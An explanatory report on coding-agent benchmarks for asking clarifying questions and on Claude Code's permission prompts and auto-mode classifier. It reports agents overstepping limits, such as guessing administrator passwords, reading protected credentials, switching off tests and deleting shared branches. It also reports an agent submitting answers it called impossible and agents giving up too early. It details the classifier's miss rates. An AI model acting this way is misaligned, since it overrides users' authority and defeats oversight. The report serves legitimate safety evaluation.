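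Every model solved significantly more problems in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden one, with a relative gain of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 54%. These percentages overstate how much the questions helped, because agents solved some problems from the summary alone. For example, an agent that solved 50% of problems in the Full setting, 25% in Hidden and 40% in Interaction would reach 80% of its Full score but recover only 60% of the drop from Full to Hidden.

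The agents also asked questions because the prompt told them that the user was holding back useful details and instructed them to ask for these. Without that instruction, they almost never asked. To test whether agents could tell when a question was needed, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave them either the complete issue or the summary and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the complete issues. Strong encouragement cut those rates to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, while Llama 3.1, when encouraged, asked questions on more than 90% of the complete issues. The summaries looked so different from the complete issues that the two should have been easy to tell apart.

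Models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only for what they could not find in it, averaging about four questions. Qwen 3 Coder, which needed an even firmer instruction to ask at all, averaged six and got about as much information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug would not know.

The gain from asking may be smaller on real vague requests, because naturally incomplete issues more often included code snippets, error messages and steps to reproduce the problem than the researchers' summaries did. Models that remember the original fixes bias the results in the other direction. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes guessed the missing details correctly from its own knowledge, which raises the Hidden score and makes asking look less valuable.

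### How HiL-Bench hides information

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a harder test at the data company Scale AI. Instead of summarising whole issues, trained annotators planted three to five blockers in each task. A blocker is a gap or contradiction that the agent cannot resolve without information from a person. The benchmark has 300 tasks with 1,131 blockers. Half the tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench that covers four programming languages. The other half ask for database queries in the language SQL. The blockers are of three kinds:

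- Missing information (42%). One task requires a warning about an outdated feature but does not give its wording or the version it should mention.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). One task asks the agent to handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean removing it, converting it or passing it on to other code.
- Contradictory information (22%). One requirement gives administrators a special privilege and another source denies it.

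Contradictions are more common in the software tasks, where they make up 31% of blockers.

The agent usually discovers a blocker only after it has started work, for example when it reads the function that the vague requirement concerns. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without a way to inspect the database. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most blockers.

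The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to compare each question with the stored blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can resolve at most one blocker. Checked against human labels, the model recognised 91% of valid questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were valid. This setup makes the results repeatable, but a colleague who received a vague question would probably ask what the agent meant.

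### Ask-F1

To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that those questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent asks 50 questions, and four of them each resolve a different blocker. Recall is 4/5 = 80% and precision is 4/50 = 8%, so Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with four questions would score 89%.

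Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not match a developer's priorities. The agent that asked four good questions still cannot finish the task, because one blocker remains. An agent that asked ten questions and resolved all five blockers would score only 67%, but it could finish. If a developer needs 20 seconds to dismiss an irrelevant question and an hour to repair a wrong assumption, the second agent is far more useful. Ask-F1 also doesn't account for when a question arrives, so ten questions in one message count the same as ten separate interruptions.

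### What the agents scored

HiL-Bench tested each model on tasks with every answer supplied in advance, then on the same tasks with only the ask_human tool. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. These are the results on the software tasks.

| Model | Passed, all answers supplied | Passed, had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
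| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |

The paper's text gives a best score of 12% on software tasks when agents had to ask, but both results tables show Claude Opus 4.6 at about 9%. Agents did better on the database tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39.3%. Trinh and colleagues suggest that software tasks lead models to fall back on common programming habits, while an undefined business term is easier to recognise as a gap.

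The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per software task, although the average task had about 3.6 blockers. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more questions than there were blockers, but only about a quarter of its questions addressed a blocker. On some database tasks, it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible as stated and then submitted an answer.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that poor judgement about when to ask, rather than a lack of coding ability, holds the agents back. That is broadly right, but the pass rates make the judgement look worse than it is, because a task fails if even one blocker remains. Suppose a task has four blockers and the agent has the same independent chance of resolving each. If that chance is 35%, the agent resolves all four only 1.5% of the time, compared with 66% of the time if the chance is 90%. Moderate improvements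 in asking can therefore greatly increase the pass rate.

Some of the loss may also come from how agents use the answers. Agents that receive every answer in advance can plan around them, while agents that ask may already have written code based on a wrong assumption. On several software tasks, agents with the ask_human tool failed because they left the work unfinished, but they passed when they had the answers from the start.

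Scores have since risen sharply. A later table in the paper shows GPT-5.5 passing 32% of the software tasks. In the current ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 passes 79.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 passes 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra passes 65.3%. These figures appear to cover the software and database tasks together. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best combined score in the original experiments, at 24%. The ranking now lists it at 38.3% without explaining the change, so the two sets of figures are not fully comparable. Within the ranking, the top two models pass about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6.

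The original models passed between 75% and 89% of all tasks when they had every answer in advance. The leading models of late 2026 are close to that range even though they have to ask for the answers. Scale Labs does not list the new models' results with full information, so the remaining gap is unknown. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, and developers may have trained newer models on them.

### Training a model to ask

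Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for what it does. A question that identified a blocker earned a reward of 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated question incurred a penalty of 0.1. At the end of the task, the model earned a further reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

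These rewards determine how many wasted questions are acceptable. Based on the per-question reward alone, asking is worthwhile if the chance *p* of hitting a blocker satisfies 0.3*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*), or *p* > 25%. In a task with four blockers, each new find also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. A developer who dislikes interruptions would want a higher threshold. The researchers did not derive the rewards from how much a question burdens a person.

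After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model improved in both Ask-F1 and pass rate on 30 tasks it had not seen. Training only on database tasks also improved its results on software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it cannot work out.

The results do not rule out a simpler explanation, which is that some of the improvement may come from learning which wording the tool accepts. Both kinds of task use the same tool, and the same model behind it decides which questions count. There are also 30 test tasks, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points. Testing the trained model with a different simulated user, or with people, would distinguish between the two explanations.

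### What the selection rules leave out

HiL-Bench includes only tasks that the reference models passed no more than 5% of the time without the ask_human tool. At least one model also had to pass each task most of the time with all the answers supplied, with a target of about 85% to 90%. The 5% limit has much the same effect as CentaurEval's filter, so the near-zero scores without help do not show how often agents need help in ordinary work.

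The annotators also rejected any blocker that a competent developer could guess, such as a limit of three retries or a standard port number. This removes the cases in which deciding whether to ask is hardest. Suppose an agent's guess is right 80% of the time, a wrong guess takes 20 minutes to fix, and a question breaks the developer's concentration for five minutes. Guessing loses four minutes on average, so the agent should not ask. Every HiL-Bench task contains something worth asking about, and an agent that asks too readily gets a lower Ask-F1 but can still pass. Ambig-SWE is more informative here because it includes complete issues, on which an agent should ask nothing.

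A ranking on HiL-Bench is therefore useful for comparing how well models notice gaps they cannot fill, but much less useful for deciding how often an agent should interrupt someone. Anthropic's records of Claude Code's stops do not settle that question either.

### Giving the agent a way to hand over

An agent can also get stuck because something in its environment is broken, even when the request is clear. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and introduced faults, such as a source folder the agent has no permission to change. They ran eight model configurations for a total of 19,371 attempts of up to 80 steps each.

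For each fault, the researchers defined in advance what an agent must observe before it can know that it needs outside help. With the locked folder, the agent must see an edit refused and then an attempt to change the permissions refused. These definitions let the researchers distinguish reasonable effort from pointless persistence.

They then compared two versions of the agent's tools. In the basic version, the agent could already finish honestly by marking its work as unverified. The other version added a tool called escalate_to_human, which ends the run and sends a report on the problem. It also told the agent to use this tool for persistent faults. These are the results for faults that only outside help could fix.

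| | Basic tools | With the handover tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that continued until the test cut them off | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average further actions after the evidence was sufficient | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

With or without the tool, agents had enough evidence to stop after about seven or eight steps, so the tool changed what they did with the evidence rather than how quickly they found it. The unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords, trying to read protected credentials and switching off tests. All the unsafe requests that the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Because agents received the tool and the instruction together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

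The effect varied widely between models. Kimi K2.5 went from running out of steps in most attempts to running out in a minority, while Qwen3-Coder 30B used the handover tool in fewer than 20% of the runs where it was needed. The researchers gave Qwen3-Coder a monitor, a set of simple rules that detects the pattern of failures and reminds the agent to reconsider. On a new set of tasks, the monitor raised the share of runs that ended in a handover from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script then repaired the fault and let the agent continue, the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The monitor did not noticeably affect tasks without faults.

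A handover tool can also make agents give up too soon. In ten runs with the tool, the agent stopped for a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although the drop was not statistically significant.

No person received these reports. A language model rated 74.1% of them as sufficient for someone to act on. Nearly all the rest fell short because the agent had not properly described what it had already changed or tested. A developer would have to work that out before taking over, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how long it would take.

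### Sessions in which the requirements arrive gradually

Real developers often start with a rough request and add details after they see the result. *SWE-INTERACT* tests agents under these conditions on 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks. The simulated user starts with a brief description, reads the agent's changes and reveals further requirements a few at a time until the agent has them all. The original task's tests then score the final code. *SWE-INTERACT* models its user on the most common type of user in *SWE-chat*, a terse expert who keeps correcting details.

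| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with the simulated user | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks and cost two to four times as much. The researchers ran the full-instruction version only once, so small differences such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's may be chance, but the drop for the stronger models is too large to be chance.

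Most failures came after the agent had received the information it needed. A model labelled the causes of 287 failed attempts. About a third of the labels were plain coding mistakes, and another third were requirements that the agent had been given earlier but never carried out. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 eventually addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, but the code still had to pass every check to succeed.

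These results suggest that a developer who can write down the whole specification at the start should do so. They do not mean that a person's involvement halves an agent's success, since the agent with full instructions had everything the user knew from the start. Kumar and colleagues found that developers who worked in steps solved more issues, but those developers broke up the work deliberately and checked each part, while the simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* holds back requirements that affect code the agent has already written.

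*UserSWE* runs the tests after every turn, which shows how quickly each agent gets to a solution. It has 72 bug-fixing tasks, 22 of which contain two linked issues. The simulated user describes the symptom clearly or vaguely and may suggest a cause, which can be correct, irrelevant or wrong. The style changes from turn to turn, following patterns measured in 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Every agent gets the same sequence of styles on a given task.

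The benchmark rewards speed by giving each solved task a score of (*K* + 1 − *k*)/*K*, where *K* is the maximum number of turns and *k* is the number used. Unsolved tasks score 0. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn. With a limit of five turns, a fix on the second turn scores 0.8 and a fix on the fifth scores 0.2.

| Agent's model | Solved by turn 1 | By turn 3 | By turn 8 | Average score |
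|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 36.1% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

GPT-6 Astra solved the fewest tasks of these four on the first turn and the most by the eighth. On a separate set of 42 ordinary single-turn tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 78.6%, against 59.5% to 64.3% for the three other leading agents, so a standard benchmark would have ranked a different agent first than the eight-turn test did. Because the two sets contain different tasks, the gap between 78.6% and 31.9% does not measure how much a vaguer request lowers the score.

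The improvement over eight turns is also probably larger than a real developer would get. The simulated user in *UserSWE* chooses what to mention partly from the test results, which can reveal a failure that no one would notice by reading the code. Real developers have to find the remaining faults themselves.

The smallest of these projects found no drop in the number of tasks solved. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) simulates one user who corrects details, one who makes vague requests and one who changes course halfway through. In a pilot with 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent solved three tasks from the original description, four with the first user, three with the vague one and four with the one who changed course.

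With each simulated user, though, four or five of the 11 runs broke something that had worked before, compared with two for the original description. In one task, the vague user asked whether a correct one-line fix covered every case, and the agent then rewrote much of the file and broke ten tests. Eleven tasks are too few to establish a difference in either direction. The simulated user also sees the reference solution, so its corrections may guide the agent towards it, which could offset the difficulty of a changing request.

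### Whether simulated users behave like people

Simulated users may make agents look better than they are. *SWE-INTERACT* cites studies which found that language models playing users are too cooperative, resemble each other in style and inflate agents' success. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one.

Two of the benchmarks tested this by changing only the user. In *SWE-INTERACT*, a neutral user that gives the requirements when asked raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 22.7% to 29.3%, and four of the five models did better with it. *UserSWE* compared its changing user with an ideal one that always describes the symptom clearly and has the right idea about the cause. GPT-6 Astra's average score on the single-issue tasks was 0.656 with the ideal user and 0.580 with the changing one. Two other agents also did better with the ideal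 user, but Kimi K3 did worse.

Only 19% of the code-changing sessions behind *UserSWE* opened with a clear symptom and a correct idea of the cause, and fewer than 1% stayed that way for five turns on the same issue. A test that simulates such an ideal user mostly measures how agents work with a kind of user they would rarely meet. It can also change the agents' ranking, because some gain more from an ideal user than others do.

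Scores also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-5.5 played the user in *SWE-INTERACT* instead of Claude Opus 4.7, it inspected the agent's work about four or five times as often and raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 22.7% to 30.7%. That difference is larger than the gap between the two strongest agents, so these benchmarks partly measure the skill of the simulated developer.

Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. In *SWE-INTERACT*, about 12% of the failure labels marked cases where the user never told the agent about a requirement that the tests checked. HiL-Bench's tool dismisses questions that are too broad and gives information only when asked. Kumar and colleagues' participants, by contrast, often supplied what they knew after seeing the agent make a mistake.

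A more realistic conversation with a simulated user does not show that the result would be the same with a real one. *SWE-INTERACT* argues that its simulated user is more lifelike because sessions run longer and the user's messages resemble those of a real session, but it does not compare outcomes with those of developers doing the same tasks. Brehme and colleagues leave a comparison with human sessions to later work. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), which scores whether an agent meets a simulated user's personal requirements, states that its acceptance score does not measure human satisfaction and that agreement with real users still needs independent checking.

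### Ratings from real users

By contrast, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* measures what real users think. Using a method named PULSE, the researchers asked people using a web version of OpenHands to rate the agent out of five stars each time it finished a piece of work. About 15,000 people took part in more than 36,000 sessions, but only 1,747 sessions received a rating, from nearly 1,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to one version of the agent.

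Because few people rate anything, PULSE also trains a model to predict ratings from features of a session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent's code reached the shared project. For each version of the agent, it then estimates:

average rating = mean of real ratings + *λ* × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

*λ* sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose the real ratings average 4.0, and the model predicts averages of 4.1 for the rated sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate is 4.0 + 0.5 × (3.9 − 4.1) = 3.9. The adjustment narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, which is only roughly true, since people who gave ratings also sent more messages.

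The choice of model affected satisfaction most. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and about 8% higher than GPT-5. Showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by about 3%.

The researchers then compared the ratings with seven benchmarks, matching each to similar work in the sessions. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven kinds of work. The benchmarks and ratings differed most for writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it about 18% lower.

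On Ambig-SWE, one of the seven benchmarks, GPT-5 scored almost 16 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4, yet users with vague requests rated GPT-5 about 6% lower. For these two models, a test with a simulated user did not predict which agent real users would prefer for the kind of work it imitates.

The size of the disagreement is uncertain. Some comparisons use as few as 35 ratings, and the overall correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences, −0.18, comes from only seven data points. The correlation for Claude Sonnet 3.7 versus Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.66, also from seven data points. Neither correlation is reliably different from zero.

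Ratings also don't measure whether the code is correct. A user may give five stars to code with a hidden fault, or two stars to a correct fix that took too long. Satisfied users were only slightly more likely to commit or share the agent's code, with correlations of about 0.1. GPT-5's sessions had 32% fewer user messages, which the researchers interpreted as people giving up early. Fewer messages could also mean the agent needed less correction, but the lower ratings and 16% fewer uploads of code to shared projects fit the researchers' interpretation better.

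## Permission prompts in Claude Code: asking before every action

Unlike a simulated user, a developer who gets dozens of requests a day may not read every question an agent sends. The best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, which originally asked for approval before every command and file edit. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of these permission prompts. In an experiment that replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of testers stopped it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and the testers had little at stake, so the exact figures may not apply to developers at work. But the gap between the testers and the automated check is so wide that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

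### The original default and how users avoided it

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a default under which the agent asked before every file write and shell command, the most demanding form of uniform checkpoint. Atlassian's HULA stopped at a few fixed stages per issue, whereas Claude Code could stop dozens of times while carrying out one instruction. Anthropic called the default deliberately conservative and acknowledged that it kept people from starting a large task and walking away. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

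Many users found ways around the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how common these were:

- Allow rules give standing permission for commands that match a pattern. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one for shell commands. A narrow rule might cover only the project's code formatter, but many were much broader. Apparently 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad as the first, because the agent can write its own Python programs.
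- Bypass mode turns off almost all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in it. Altogether, 62% of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

A safer way to reduce prompts is to run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses they can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. But users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and it interferes with work that needs the network.

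Asking before every action therefore left many users with almost no checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

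### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the August figures put the rate at 97%. Neither rate proves that users had stopped reading the prompts. If 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of commands, close to the 100% approved by someone who accepts every prompt without reading it. Anthropic says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

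The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. The rejection rate fell by more than half, perhaps because users paid less attention or because agents proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of people answering prompts probably changed too, since some users had moved to auto mode or written new allow rules.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of the requests to carry out a single action, so they do not approve everything they see. One likely reason for the difference is that plans concern the things users know most about, such as what they want and which approach suits the project. In Anthropic's usage records, users made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to the agent. Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* notes that most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line,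 which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of a file edit.

However, the 39% includes more than caught errors, because a user who likes a plan but wants one small addition has to choose the option to keep planning, which presumably counts as a rejection. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to spend time reading it. Still, correcting a plan can change every step that follows, while refusing a command usually changes only one step.

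Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, because people may not notice or admit the change.

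*Habituation at the Gate* found a similar trend in code review. As reviewers of agents' pull requests gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This suggests declining scrutiny, but experienced reviewers also took longer to respond, perhaps because of a backlog. Better code from newer agents could also explain some of the rise in approvals.

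### One dangerous command among routine ones

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which the tester should have refused, in place of the real one. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

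Testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, the automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases the tester stopped a command that auto mode allowed. Both stopped the command in 137 cases, and neither did in 110.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
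| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the check alone and 800 more than the person alone. Adding the person to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The person helped so little partly because testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous from the prompt text.

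In an invented example where one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command and each prompt takes 5 seconds to answer, a developer spends about 1.4 hours on prompts for each dangerous command. A developer who stops 13.6% of these commands spends about 10 hours for each one stopped. If an automated check is already running and the developer catches only 6 more per 1,053 dangerous commands, each additional catch takes about 240 hours. That might be worthwhile if the command would destroy a company's customer records, but not if it would delete a folder that the developer can restore in a minute.

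Approval fatigue explains only part of the failure. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in coding agents, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the timing of the swap. If it did not, testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster throughout.

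Even at the start, though, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts would therefore have helped only a little unless testers also read them more closely. Some may have been used to approving prompts in their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what it did in a test environment. Clearer prompts would help people who do not understand the command, but only if they read it.

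### How far the experiment applies to developers at work

Anthropic designed the automated check, paid for the comparison and sells the product that the result favours. The developer Willison (2026) agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants someone independent to confirm Anthropic's safety results. This is reasonable, especially since Anthropic's article does not list the commands used in the comparison. A check may do better on commands that fit the categories its makers had in mind. An outside team could repeat the experiment with commands chosen by people who had not worked on the check.

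The testers also did not own the code, had no customers to lose or colleagues who would have to repair the damage, and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A developer connected to a company's live database would probably stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even three times the testers' rate would be only 41%, less than half of auto mode's 89%.

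The experiment's results also omit how often testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same score without recognising any danger. Claude Code users reject only about 3% of prompts in real work, which suggests that the testers could somewhat distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones, although the testers and the users are different people.

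A study of everyday tasks suggests that people can do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of those actions.

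Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers:

- The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved.
- There were only 18 prompts.
- More than a third of the actions went too far, so participants had frequent reminders that some prompts deserved a refusal.

The comparison is limited because some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were mild enough for people to welcome. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which lowered the score even though allowing the call posed little danger.

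Yan also tested two ways of asking less often. In one group, an automated reviewer allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the person. This group stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions. The gap of about 6 points between this group and the one asked about every action could be due to chance, since the groups had only 34 and 44 people. Selective prompting therefore demanded less of people's attention without a clear loss of protection, but only because the reviewer referred all 7 actions that went too far.

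A third group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. After statistical adjustment, the share of unrequested actions this group stopped was 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action. The rules were seldom at fault, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

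### When auto mode involves the user

Auto mode began as a preview for some customers on 24 March 2026 and reached all Claude Code users on 10 July. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since done the same on its other plans.

The agent can usually read files and edit those within the project without a check, since the developer can inspect and undo the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most actions outside the project first go to a second model, the classifier, which blocks any that would destroy data, send it to untrusted places or go beyond what the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tries to delete them from the shared server. The classifier would block this, because the user may have meant only the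 copies on their own machine.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. The user sees a notification and can approve the action if it was legitimate. Claude Code also uses selective escalation: if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

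Users can also add their own checkpoints, either with a rule that requires approval for a particular command or with an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying", which makes the classifier block matching actions until the user lifts the instruction. Auto mode suspends the broad allow rules that many users wrote to avoid prompts, so the classifier checks the commands those rules would have approved.

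The classifier can be set to interrupt less often, but it then misses more dangerous actions. In March, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A quick first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. When a slower second pass reconsidered the actions the first had flagged, wrong blocks fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. For a developer whose agent has 200 actions checked in a day, the second pass cuts wrong blocks from 17 to about one. Because the 17% is based on 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

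Anthropic admitted at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment compared the classifier with typical behaviour, so it does not contradict that. Anthropic's case for changing the default is that few people approve every action carefully. The company still recommends manually reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

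The 89% also applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. They stress that this workload differs from the one Anthropic measured. A person can contribute most when a request is ambiguous, because the user knows what they meant.

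*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares five commercial agents and objects that users often must choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control. Claude Code users have some influence over the reviewer through rules and stated boundaries, but they still cannot know in advance how it will judge a new case.

### Harm and output in real sessions

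Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant anything at least as severe as deleting rows from a company's live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

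The gap is consistent with the experiment, but it is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the chance of being flagged may depend on the mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions is 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones is 72. Auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions despite having slightly more serious harm overall. Comparing harm per 1,000 sessions or per 1,000 actions would avoid this problem.

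Users also chose their own mode. Careful developers often return to manual approval for work on production systems, as Anthropic recommends, so manual sessions may include more work where a mistake can do serious damage. But people may use auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, which have more chances for something to go wrong. Without random assignment, the size and even the direction of the remaining bias are unknown.

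The same problem affects the finding that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. People who adopt a new mode early are likely to be heavy users already. Time saved on prompts should raise output somewhat, but the 25% figure does not isolate that effect.

In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, typically runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., which would be impossible if the agent needed approval every few steps.

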